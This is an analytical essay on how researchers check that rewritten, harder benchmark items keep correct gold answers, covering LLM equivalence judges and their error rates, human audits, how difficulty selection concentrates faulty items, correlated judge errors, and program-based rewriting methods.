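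At least one faulty item seems to have survived these checks. In the task about duplicate questions, one pair asked whether a person could learn mixed martial arts (MMA), at 26 in the first question and at 24 in the second, and was labelled "not equivalent". The rewrite changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?", which makes the two questions nearly the same, but the label stayed the same and models that answered "equivalent" were marked wrong. Under the benchmark's rules, at least four of the five reviewers must have approved the old label. Reviewers had to get 85% of a batch of practice items right to qualify, but those who did averaged only 80% to 89% on unaltered items, depending on the task.

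People also misjudge unaltered texts, so a human check needs some of those for comparison. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original reviews of films and businesses along with versions altered by nine word-swapping programs. Participants gave the expected label, positive or negative, to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. The figure for altered texts was 55.4% with two of the programs, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 87.5% with the best.

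Dyrmishi and colleagues treat the remaining 28.14% of altered texts as ones whose meaning had changed for human readers. This is too simple, because people also disagreed with the label on 11.22% of the originals. Suppose that every damaged text had taken on the opposite label and that people read altered texts as accurately as originals. If f is the damaged share, then

0.8878 × (1 − f) + 0.1122 × f = 0.7186

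which gives f ≈ 22%. If the damaged texts had instead become so unclear that readers were guessing, 0.5 would replace 0.1122 and f would be about 44%. The true share depends on how the texts failed, which the labels alone don't show.

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, had five workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts that had fooled a classifier. The original label still held for 67.6% of them, including about 81% for abusive comments but only about half for sentiment. One program had changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". Abusive comments may keep their label more often because many contain several abusive words. Asthana and colleagues didn't compare these ratings with ratings of the original texts, and they counted a neutral rating as a changed label, so the figures may overstate how often the alterations changed the right answer.

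All of these programs were much cruder than a current language model, so their error rates don't apply to HARDEN. But the rates show how often an edit can pass an automatic similarity check and still change the answer.

### Participants who accepted almost everything

Kumaran and colleagues ran two studies of HARDEN's correctness check. In one, they recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They screened for people in accounting or finance to review FinQA items and people in healthcare to review PubMedQA items, but did not otherwise verify the participants' expertise.

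For each benchmark, the study used 20 variants from real HARDEN runs, ten that the check had passed and ten it had rejected. Participants first saw the original item, learned that its answer was correct, and explained how the text supported it. They then saw the variant with the changes highlighted, decided whether the answer was still correct, and gave a reason. Three people judged each variant, and the majority decided.

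The majorities accepted 39 of the 40 variants, including all 20 that the check had passed and 19 of the 20 that it had rejected. The one variant they turned down was from FinQA.

In their appendix, Kumaran and colleagues report the participants' accuracy as 55% on FinQA and 50% on PubMedQA. The reference labels came from the check itself, so scoring participants this way assumes that the check was always right. Participants accepted 19 of the 20 variants that the check rejected. Each of those 19 was either invalid or wrongly rejected, and the study has no independent labels to show which.

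The participants probably missed some real faults. Their instructions described each variant as designed to be harder for an AI model, which may have led them to see the changes as deliberate and harmless. They had also just explained why the answer was correct, which would make it easy to reuse the same reasoning. The check probably rejected some sound variants, because it is instructed to reject when in doubt.

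False acceptances matter more for the benchmark, and the study provides almost no evidence about them. Participants approved every variant that the check had passed, but they also approved 19 of 20 rejected variants, so they would probably have approved most faulty variants that the check had missed.

### Twenty-one pairs with labels from co-authors

The other study tested whether the check could recognise an invalid variant. Kumaran and colleagues assembled 25 FinQA pairs, each an original and an altered version. They altered 15 by hand, ten of them to try to make the gold answer wrong. A model altered the other ten, making either the smallest realistic change that would invalidate the answer (a "counterfactual") or a stronger change to the decisive evidence (a "label flip"). Co-authors then judged whether the gold answer still held, and the team dropped the four pairs on which the co-authors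 disagreed.

| How the pair was made | Pairs made | Pairs on which co-authors agreed | Pairs on which the check matched them |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, meant to be invalid | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| By hand, meant to stay valid | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| By a model, counterfactual | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| By a model, label flip | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The co-authors judged that one of the pairs meant to be invalid was still valid. That leaves 17 invalid pairs and four valid ones. The check passed two of the invalid pairs, a false acceptance rate of 12%, and rejected one of the valid pairs, a false rejection rate of 25%. With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, about 3% to 34% for false acceptance and 5% to 70% for false rejection.

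In the false rejection, a table header had changed, and the check treated the old header as necessary even though the accompanying text made up for the change. In one of the false acceptances, the location no longer matched, but all the numbers needed for the calculation were still there. This would happen if, for example, a question asked about offices in Texas and the table now gave the same figures for Ohio. The arithmetic would still produce the gold answer, but the table would no longer support it.

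In the other false acceptance, a time period in a table had shifted, as if payments due in one to three years had moved under the heading "three to five years". Altering period labels is one of the ten kinds of edit that HARDEN uses on FinQA, so the search can produce this kind of fault. All three judge calls agreed in each of the three errors, so requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority would not have stopped either false acceptance.

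The check caught all ten faults planted by a model but missed two of the seven made by hand (29%), and these two were its only false acceptances. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the model's faults may be more explicit than natural ones, since the model was given the gold answer and told to invalidate it. In a real search, the mutation model is meant to keep the answer right, so any fault is accidental. The faults made by hand are probably a better guide to accidental ones, but seven are too few for a reliable estimate.

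The co-authors' judgements also show how hard these decisions are. They split on four of the 15 pairs altered by hand and overruled the intended label on another. Kumaran and colleagues left the four split pairs out of all their results. It would be useful to know whether the check rejected those pairs, as a good check probably should, because an item whose answer experts can't agree on is a poor test item.

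No study of this kind exists for PubMedQA, where HARDEN lowered scores the most. The only human evidence for that benchmark comes from the participants, who accepted all 20 variants they saw. There is no human evidence for ContractNLI. Kumaran and colleagues describe their check as a useful but incomplete filter, which seems fair for FinQA, but its error rate on the other two benchmarks is unknown.

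To estimate what share of accepted variants are faulty, developers need to know how often the mutation model breaks an item, as well as the check's error rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variants reaching the check are invalid. At the rates measured on FinQA, including a 12% false acceptance rate, the check would pass about 12 of these and 675 of the 900 valid ones, so fewer than 2% of the accepted variants would be faulty. If half of the 1,000 were invalid, the share would be about 14%.

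### Reviews of variants that had already passed

Another kind of audit takes less work because it reviews only variants that a check has accepted and counts the bad ones. Wang and colleagues, whose GPT-4 pipeline wrote the cow version of the duck problem, reviewed 115 variants that had passed their double check. They took five for each combination of dataset and type of edit, all from variants that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. They judged 110 accurate and the other five (4.3%) faulty.

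The share of faulty items in the whole set was probably lower than 4.3%, because faulty items tend to be more common among those a model gets wrong. However, the researchers were reviewing their own system's output. Only 30 of the 115 variants were paraphrases or had added noise, the two types of edit meant to keep the gold answer. The others had new questions or new answers, so the 4.3% is not an estimate for answer-preserving edits.

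*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) includes a larger review, covering 1,072 pairs of reworded questions from three benchmarks. Five annotators divided the pairs among them and judged whether the two wordings "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the automatic check on 96.9% to 98.0% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark. The check appears to have accepted all these pairs, in which case the annotators considered 2% to 3% of the accepted rewordings faulty. But an annotator who always said yes would then have agreed with the check every time, and HARDEN's participants came close to doing that. The review doesn't report how often annotators agreed with one another, and a sample of accepted pairs can't show how many sound rewordings the check rejected.

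In the CatAttack search, by contrast, only 60% of the successful rewrites kept the original meaning. A 2% fault rate among ordinary rewordings may therefore not hold for variants that a search chose because a model fails them.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, June 2026) audited process reward models, which score the individual steps of a worked solution. The researchers altered solutions in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged, then checked whether the scores changed. Three graduate researchers in mathematics or language processing reviewed 500 altered solutions without knowing which alteration had been made or how the models had scored it. Their agreement was substantial (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

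| Alteration | Final answer changed | Reasoning damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Adding redundant steps | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Reordering steps | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Adding phrases such as "clearly" | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Shihab and colleagues count an alteration as invalid if it damages the reasoning, even when the final answer is unchanged. That is the right standard for a model that scores steps, but for an item graded only on its final answer, the lower figures in the middle column are more relevant. The choice of standard changes the rate by a factor of two to five.

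These edits followed fixed rules, so the audit measures the reliability of the rules rather than of an LLM judge. Reordering was the riskiest edit because it relies on a map of which steps depend on which, and the map could be wrong for complicated solutions. Shihab and colleagues removed the flagged solutions, but reviewers had checked only some of the 5,000 generated, and some of the rest presumably have similar faults.

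### When models disagree with the gold answer

Checks that re-solve an item treat disagreement with the gold answer as a warning, but these warnings can be false. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged a question whenever at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the gold answer. A language model then reviewed 998 flagged questions and found that the gold answer was correct in 65.4% of them, making those warnings false. It found that the models' preferred answer was correct instead in 23.8% and that both answers were wrong in 1.6%. Another 9.1% remained uncertain.

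If a developer had discarded every flagged question, about two-thirds of them would thus have been sound. A judge much stronger than the average voter should do better. But nobody had rewritten these questions, and false warnings should be more common on items designed to mislead models.

Two people reviewed 50 of the language model's decisions, including examples of all four outcomes, and confirmed 46 (92%, with an interval of 81% to 97%). This is more informative than reviewing acceptances alone, because it can also reveal wrong rejections.

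*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports an even better figure, 98% precision, for a language model that looks for invalid questions. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are invalid, so it doesn't count the invalid questions the model missed. Experts found about 30 invalid questions in a sample of 100, but 93.3% of these had grading problems, such as software failing to recognise a correct response because of its wording. Only about one question was ambiguous, and about one had a wrong answer key. Rewriting tends to introduce these last two faults, and two examples are too few to show that the model can find them.

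### Testing a check with planted faults

Reviewing a check's past verdicts is slow and may turn up few invalid variants, so a tester can instead plant as many faults as they need. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tools for testing LLM judges, does this for judges that grade responses. It inverts the meaning of some responses, which should change the judge's verdict, and paraphrases, lengthens or shortens others, which should not. An equivalence check also needs both kinds of test, because a check that rejected everything would catch every planted fault. The co-authors' set for HARDEN has only four valid pairs, so it is a weak test of whether the check wrongly rejects valid variants.

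Planted faults should include subtle ones. Changing the price of Janet's eggs from $2 to $3 tests very little. A tester could instead remove the clause about the remaining milk from the cow problem, add a footnote that limits the price to spring and summer, add a second revenue row that makes another figure defensible, or add a contract clause that settles a matter labelled "not mentioned". Testers should report results for obvious and subtle faults separately, since HARDEN's check caught all of the model-made faults and would have looked perfect if tested only on those.

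A model can write subtle faults in bulk, but they need checking too. For *FaithformBench* (2026), a language model changed 12,784 steps in mathematical solutions, under instructions to make each step invalid while keeping as much of it as possible. On average, three judge models rated 97.8% of the changed steps as invalid. People agreed with one of the judges, GPT-5.2, 95.9% of the time overall but only 90.0% on GSM8K, which has the easiest problems. Leaving out the failed changes made almost no difference to the benchmark's own results. Such failures would matter more in a test of a good check, because if 2% of the "invalid" variants are valid, a perfect check will appear to have a false acceptance rate of 2%.

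Planted faults can also be too easy to spot because of their style. Shihab and colleagues planted calculation errors, reversed logic and flipped signs in correct solutions, then checked 200 of the results for this problem and found that 98% kept the tone and formatting of the original. Real faults from earlier searches avoid the problem, and the set should include them whenever possible, once reviewers have confirmed them.

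The test should use the same mutation model and judge as the real pipeline. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares the judgments of models and people on whether an edit changed a text's correct label. Agreement depended heavily on how the judge was related to the model that wrote the edits. The kinds of judge that performed best on the underlying task still agreed only weakly with people, so a model that solves items well may still check them badly. HARDEN uses the same model to mutate items and to judge them, and Kumaran and colleagues didn't test another judge.

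For verdicts on real variants, reviewers should see similar numbers of acceptances and rejections. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) uses this approach to check a judge of proofs that models had translated into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. In balanced samples of 100 verdicts each, people agreed with 94 of the judge's verdicts on statements and 90 of its verdicts on proofs. Kumaran and colleagues also balanced the sample they gave participants, but this didn't help because the participants accepted nearly everything.

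Reviewers therefore need a test of their own. Mixing planted faults into their work shows how many they catch, and adding sound variants shows how often they object without cause. If these rates are h and a, and reviewers object to a share q of the variants under study, an estimate of the truly faulty share is

f = (q − a) / (h − a)

For example, suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted faults, object to 5% of sound variants, and object to 8% of the variants that a check has passed. The estimated faulty share is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. The estimate is useless when reviewers object to planted faults barely more often than to sound variants, and HARDEN's study with participants does not rule out that possibility. Reviewers who fail the test need training, more time or a better display before anyone treats their verdicts as a standard. Asking them to work out the answer from the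 variant before they see the gold answer would probably help, because they could no longer reuse the original reasoning.

The result is an adjudicated set, meaning variants that people have carefully reviewed and judged valid or invalid. The set has to be fairly large. If a check accepts none of 20 invalid variants, its actual false acceptance rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). To lower that limit to 2%, the check would have to reject all of about 150 invalid variants. The limit applies to subtle faults only if all of those variants have subtle faults.

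## Why selecting for difficulty concentrates wrong answers

An equivalence check that makes few mistakes can still leave a hardened benchmark with many wrong recorded answers. A search such as HARDEN keeps the variants on which the model scores lowest, and a variant whose recorded answer is wrong gets a low score even when the model solves it.

### From 4% back to 19%

Let p be the share of variants that are invalid when they reach the check, a the share of invalid variants that the check accepts, and b the share of valid variants that it accepts. The invalid share of the accepted variants is then

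pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

On the 21 FinQA pairs that HARDEN's co-authors labelled, the check accepted 2 of 17 invalid variants and 3 of 4 valid ones, so a = 2/17 and b = 3/4. Nobody has measured p, the share of variants that are invalid before the check, and the 20% used here is an assumption. Out of 1,000 variants, the check would accept about 24 of the 200 invalid ones and 600 of the 800 valid ones, reducing the invalid share from 20% to 3.8%.

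Now suppose the task model fails 15% of the valid variants and 90% of the invalid ones, and the developer keeps only those the model fails. That leaves 90 valid variants and about 21 invalid ones, so the invalid share is 19%, nearly what it was before the check.

Before the check, the odds that a variant is invalid are 1 to 4. The check multiplies these odds by a/b, or about 0.16, and the selection multiplies them by 0.90/0.15, which is 6. Together they multiply the odds by 0.94, so the selection almost exactly cancels the check's effect. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

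| Assumption changed | Invalid share after the check | Invalid share after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 19% |
| 5% of variants invalid at the start | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| 50% of variants invalid at the start | 14% | 48% |
| Check accepts 2 of 7 invalid variants, its record on faults made by hand | 8.7% | 36% |
| Task model fails 50% of invalid variants | 3.8% | 12% |
| Task model fails 2% of valid variants | 3.8% | 64% |

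The measured inputs come from very little data. The value of b comes from four variants, and the invalid share after selection could range from about 5% to about 63%, depending on where a and b fall within their 95% intervals. Other judges may also be much more lenient. Yuan and colleagues inspected 80 questions generated by their BenchMaker system and found six faulty ones. Their LLM judge had flagged three of the six, along with two sound questions. A check with those error rates would leave 44% of the selected items invalid.

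The last row of the table matters most for the future of these methods because, as models improve, they fail fewer valid items but are still marked wrong on items whose recorded answer is wrong. Vendrow and colleagues found this in older benchmarks that nobody had rewritten. In GSM8K, SVAMP and two other sets, the percentage of faulty questions was higher than the error rates reported for leading models.

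### Forty-four chances per seed

HARDEN generates up to 44 variants for each seed. If they were independent, each would have a probability of pa, or 2.4%, of being invalid and passing the check. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0235)⁴⁴ ≈ 65%

About 26 valid variants would also pass, and the search returns only one variant. If an invalid variant always had the lowest score, up to 65% of the seeds would end up with a wrong answer. If invalid variants scored no lower than valid ones, the figure would be about 4%. The actual figure lies between these limits and depends on how much lower invalid variants score, which nobody has measured.

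The variants aren't independent either, because after the first generation each one is an edit of an earlier winner. Some seeds are probably easier to break than others. Both effects would concentrate the faults in fewer seeds, so fewer than 65% of seeds would have any. But if a faulty variant becomes the parent, its descendants usually inherit the fault, and the search may then have few valid variants to choose from.

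Kumaran and colleagues constrain their search partly because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. Among ordinary test items, a low score is a fair sign of difficulty. But a search that tries dozens of edits to lower the score will also find ways to do so without making the item harder, and one of the most effective is to leave the item with a wrong recorded answer.

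HARDEN's search also reuses the kinds of edit whose variants have passed the checks and scored low, so it would come to favour any kind that often changes the right answer in a way the check misses. Altered period labels, which the check missed in one of the co-authors' pairs, could be an example. Kumaran and colleagues don't report whether the search came to favour such edits.

### What the rule against zero scores removes

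HARDEN discards any variant that the task model gets wrong in all ten responses, which removes many variants whose answer has changed. For example, a variant of the duck problem might include the parrot that eats two eggs but leave out the neighbour who replaces them. The right answer is now $14, but every fact behind the old answer is still in the text, so a check that looks for those facts could pass the variant. A competent model answers 14 every time and never matches the recorded 18, so the search drops the variant.

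The invalid variant can still be kept if the model occasionally overlooks the parrot. If this happens in 5% of its responses, the variant has a 40% chance of at least one match in ten responses, and when there is a match, there is usually only one. The variant then scores 0.1, the lowest score HARDEN allows, so it ranks as harder than nearly every valid variant. Accidental matches should be more common on benchmarks with only three labels.

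The rule misses most ambiguous variants, because some responses follow the reading behind the gold answer and others don't. HARDEN's tie-break then favours them because it rewards varied answers, which ambiguous questions tend to draw. Kumaran and colleagues treat uncertainty as part of difficulty. On the items the search made harder, semantic entropy rose by 0.28 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. That rise could come from hard questions or from questions with two defensible answers, and entropy alone can't distinguish them.

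The assumed 90% failure rate for the task model on invalid variants is probably too high for variants that pass the check. A change subtle enough to escape the judge may escape the task model too. The model then gives the old answer, the grader marks it right, and the search is unlikely to keep the variant. A variant does harm when the judge misses the change but the task model detects it. This can happen even with a much stronger judge, because HARDEN's judge checks the problem for each fact on a list, while the task model just reads the problem.

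### Datasets that keep only what models fail

Selection can concentrate doubtful answers even when nobody edits the items. In adversarial filtering, developers collect candidate items and keep those that one or more models get wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting such items is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They objected mainly that the filter removes items testing skills the filtering model has already mastered, and that a new model can top the rankings by making different errors from that model rather than fewer errors. They also called for more reliable labels, but didn't argue that filtering makes labels worse.

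Later the same year, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), including Bowman, provided evidence on that point in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They tested a filter called AFLite with 18 models. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of random subsets of the items. It removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until few such items remain. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

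Phang and colleagues used the five crowdworker labels on each MNLI item to measure how much people agreed about the items left after filtering. Agreement was lower when the filtering model was stronger. Items that the filter removed in its first round had high agreement throughout. The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filtering model, so comparisons came to depend on the most disputed labels.

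Low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They defend using disputed items when models must predict how people's labels divide, but a method that keeps one gold answer per item can't measure this. They suggest that filtering with a varied group of models might make the rankings more stable. It would not resolve the disputed labels, which appeared with every filtering model.

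Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, went through a similar filter. The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). A question with a wrong recorded answer nearly always survives this filter. If 5% of submitted questions had wrong answers and the models could solve 80% of the sound ones, about 21% of the surviving questions would have wrong answers.

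The company FutureHouse reviewed the exam's chemistry and biology questions and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's developers later ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%. Selection is probably not the only cause, since The Decoder reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

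*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* audited cybersecurity tests and found wrong gold answers in about a quarter of the questions it flagged and checked. A developer who built a "hard" benchmark from those questions would start with at least that share of wrong answers. The audit doesn't give an error rate for all the questions, so it can't show how much the selection raised the rate.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

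HARDEN decides each verdict by a majority of three calls. In the co-authors' study, its check made three errors, and the calls were unanimous each time. If the calls erred independently, each would have to accept about 21% of invalid variants to produce a majority error rate of 12%, and most wrong majorities would be split two to one. All three errors would then be unanimous only about once in a thousand times, so the three votes seem to provide little more information than one.

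Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither, which is the same decision that entailment filters make. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority served as the right answer. Kohli converts the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes:

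n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

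The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). In a simulation with independent errors, the majority was right on about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors were independent. Raising the temperature or rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation between the judges' errors, and asking them to reason step by step increased it.

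Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most of the crowd didn't choose. That can't fully explain the correlation, because it was slightly higher (0.44) on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right choices are fixed in advance. Both tests involve classification, and neither measures performance on equivalence checks.

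*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster judges. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort, and moving to each vendor's higher tier didn't remove the correlation. Possible causes include literal reading and similar training, but the study could not separate them.

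*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to grade other models. This judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked right answers wrong when its own answers were different. In an equivalence check, a judge that overlooks the parrot will reach 18 by itself, find that this matches the gold answer, and accept the faulty variant.

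Human labels are hard to avoid in this situation. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model under test, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human-verified labels needed by more than half.

Using the same model to write and to judge, as HARDEN does, probably makes the problem worse. The model presumably avoids the faults it can detect when it writes, so the faults that reach the check are mostly ones it missed, and it checks for them with the same abilities. Its false acceptance rate on these faults could be well above the measured 12%.

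Choosing a judge from another company may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that judges were especially generous to models from their own provider. But Kohli found that errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families. The three most closely matched pairs each combined models from two companies, and the closest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

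### How low the share can go

A second judge is still useful if its errors are only partly independent of the first's. If a second judge with the same error rates as HARDEN's check also had to accept each variant, and the two judges' errors were fully independent, the second would miss 12% of the faults the first missed, and the invalid share after selection would fall from 19% to about 4%. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, it would miss 46% of them, and the share would be about 11%. At that correlation, the pair would accept about 64% of valid variants, down from 75%, which is a small loss when variants are easy to generate.

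Kohli cites an earlier study by Verga and colleagues (2024) in which panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. According to Kohli, the results differ because Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average judge, while the nine-judge study compared its panel with the best one. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the sentence pairs, and their panel beat that average by 4.5 points. A developer without labelled data can't know which judge is best, so a panel may well be the safer choice.

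A more accurate judge could help as much as adding an independent second one. If a check accepted only 2% of invalid variants and 90% of valid ones, the invalid share after selection would be about 3%. A judge much stronger than the task model, told to look for what an edit adds, might reach those rates on short word problems. Nobody has yet measured this on variants from a real search, and the rates seem optimistic for long contracts.

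Developers can also run their most careful check last. HARDEN returns at most one variant per seed, so reviewers would have to read 200 variants for each benchmark and model instead of thousands. If they caught 80% of the faults and objected to 5% of the sound variants, a 19% share of invalid variants would fall to just under 5%. For multiple-choice items, Bowman and Dahl suggest that developers can keep some debatable answers by making all the other options clearly wrong.

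Whether the remaining faults matter depends on how the models answer the faulty items. Yuan and colleagues argue that these items need not affect the significance of a ranking if the two models compared are equally accurate on them. The faults then scale the estimated gap and its standard error by the same factor, so the observed gap still shrinks. With 19% of items faulty, a true lead of 4 points appears as about 3.2 points, and detecting it takes roughly 50% more items.

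Equal accuracy is also unlikely for variants like the one with the parrot, because a careful model is more likely to account for the change. Suppose one model solves 90% of valid items and matches the outdated answer on 10% of faulty ones, while a weaker model solves 85% of valid items and matches the outdated answer on 60% of faulty ones. The better model leads 87% to 84% when 3.8% of items are faulty, but trails 75% to 80% when 19% are.

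## Answers computed by programs and formal rules

All the checks so far depend on a model or a person judging that the old answer still fits the new text. The alternative is to change the item by a rule that either cannot affect the answer or lets a program compute the new one. Nobody then has to judge the answer, although somebody may still have to check that the text describes the problem the program solves.

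### Templates and reasoning graphs

The simplest rule is a template. *GSM-Symbolic* has 100 of them, which also served as the basis for GSM-NoOp. Each template lists the possible values for every name or number that can vary, and the conditions those values must meet together. In a template for the duck problem, the ducks lay x eggs, and Janet eats y, bakes with z and sells the rest at $p each, so the answer is (x − y − z)p. The template must require x to be larger than y + z. Otherwise, a program could pick x = 6, y = 3 and z = 4, which would leave Janet with −1 eggs to sell.

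A program confirmed that the original values met the conditions and gave the original answer, and that none of those values remained in the template's text. The researchers then read ten random samples from each template. After testing the models, they also reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. This last review is a good way to find wrong answers in school arithmetic, but on a very hard benchmark it would flag many sound questions.

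Each template produced 50 versions, for 5,000 items in all, so one mistake in a template can spoil 50 items. For example, the wording of the problem about Pancho's walks contradicts its gold answer. The problem would still pass the automatic checks because its formula reproduces that answer, and all 50 versions would repeat the contradiction.

Changing a problem's numbers adds little difficulty for a strong model. GPT-4o's score hardly changed when the new numbers stayed close to the original ranges. Scores fell as problems gained clauses, but the longer problems also needed longer formulas to compute their answers.

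*DARG* (Zhang, Chen and Yang, 2024) uses GPT-4 Turbo to work out each problem's formula as a graph whose nodes are numbers and whose links are operations. For the duck problem, the graph would subtract 3 and 4 from 16 and multiply the result by 2. A program computes the graph's answer, and if it differs from the gold answer, GPT-4 Turbo tries again. Another program then enlarges the graph, for example by splitting a starting number into two, and computes the new answer. If Janet now has two pens of ducks that lay nine and eight eggs, the answer becomes (9 + 8 − 3 − 4) × 2, or $20.

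A graph can match the gold answer and still be wrong. For example, a graph that added the 16 eggs to the $2 price would also give 18. A greater risk is that the story, which GPT-4 Turbo also writes, may not fit the enlarged graph. To check this, Zhang and colleagues gave the story to a model that wrote and ran code to solve it, and accepted the item if the result equalled the graph's answer. This is blind re-solving with more reliable arithmetic, so it still depends on a model reading the story correctly.

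Claude 3 Opus scored 95% on the original problems, but its accuracy dropped by 54.2% when the longest chain of steps grew by four. Some faulty items apparently got through, because one of Zhang and colleagues' categories for GPT-4 Turbo's failures includes incorrect labels.

### Edits to programs and database queries

A rule can change the text of a program without changing what the program does. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, used such rules to build CETBench, which tests whether models can tell if two programs are equivalent. They defined seven kinds of edit, each with a form that preserves the program's behaviour and a form that breaks it. Four are shown here.

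| Edit | Form that preserves behaviour | Form that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping if and else | Negate the condition and swap the two branches | Negate the condition only |
| Renaming a variable | Rename it everywhere | Miss one or more places |
| Reordering | Swap two statements that don't depend on each other | Swap two that do |
| Changing the type of loop | Turn a "for" loop into an equivalent "while" loop | Make a mistake in updating the counter |

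Oza and colleagues also ran each edited program on the tests that came with the original problem. A program had to pass every test if the edit was meant to be harmless, and fail at least one if the edit was meant to break it. They discarded programs that did not behave as intended. Such checks are needed because a rule that is sound in theory can go wrong in practice. For instance, when a "for" loop is rewritten as a "while" loop, a command that skips to the next round may also skip the line that advances the counter, so the program never finishes.

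The results suggest why running tests is better than asking a model to judge equivalence. When Oza and colleagues made only harmless edits to two copies of a correct program, GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, labelled the copies equivalent 90.5% of the time. It detected 93.0% of the cases in which an edit had broken one copy. But it labelled two differently written correct solutions to the same easy problem equivalent only about 54% of the time. A check with that record would discard nearly half of the sound rewrites, although a few of the rejected pairs may differ on some input that no test covers.

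Database items work in a similar way. Each has a question in English, a database, and a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The query's result is the gold answer. One of the two methods in *SQLMorph* (Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the names of tables and columns, so that "WaterTemperature" becomes "WtTp", and can make the same changes in the question. Rerunning the query confirms that the result is the same.

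The rerun cannot show whether the question still makes sense. In the paper's example, a question about the average number of bonds that iodine atoms have becomes one about "bnds" and "atms". A chemist could probably work this out, but "atms" could also mean atmospheres. Three question-answering systems lost between 6.7% and 23.9% of their accuracy, depending on the system and which names had changed. Malekpour and colleagues included only questions that a system had answered correctly before the renaming, so random variation between runs could only lower these scores.

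The other method adds a table to the query, and GPT-4o rewrites the question to match. Running the new query gives the answer, which may differ from the original. Suppose a query adds up what each customer has spent. If the new query links every purchase to a product catalogue, the total leaves out purchases of unlisted products and counts a purchase twice if the catalogue lists the product twice. That total is correct for the new query, but the rewritten question has to describe the same calculation.

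People compared the question with the query in all 58 items this method produced. The two matched in 43 (74.1%). In another eight (13.8%), the question gained some context but did not fully specify the added table or columns. In the remaining seven (12.1%), the question no longer expressed the query's intent and needed correcting. Malekpour and colleagues nevertheless scored the systems on all 58. The strongest system, CHESS, fell from 63.3% on the seeds to 44.8%, and another, DIN-SQL, fell from 60.0% to 32.8%. If a correct reading of the seven questions that needed correcting always leads to the wrong query, even a perfect system would score only 88%, so faulty questions could explain a good part of these falls.

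### Combining the answer options

A purely logical rule can make multiple-choice questions harder. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes LogiHard, which turns four answer options into statements I to IV and builds new options from them. Suppose the statements for the duck problem are that Janet makes (I) $14, (II) $18, (III) $26 or (IV) $32. Since only II is right, the new options "II or IV" and "not III" are right, and "only I" and "none of them" are wrong. The solver has to select every right option. Once we know that exactly one statement is right, logic determines whether each new option is right, so no model has to check them.

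GPT-5.4 answered 57.5% of difficult ordinary questions correctly but only 31.7% of the combined ones. On 128 questions from MMLU, accuracy fell from 89.84% to 42.86%. Thirty graduate-level volunteers' scores fell less, from 84.0% to 79.5%, but they answered a fixed set of 30 questions, while an adaptive procedure chose the models' questions. Much of the difficulty comes from having to find all the right options. Models scored 31.2% when one option was right and 12.4% when two or more were.

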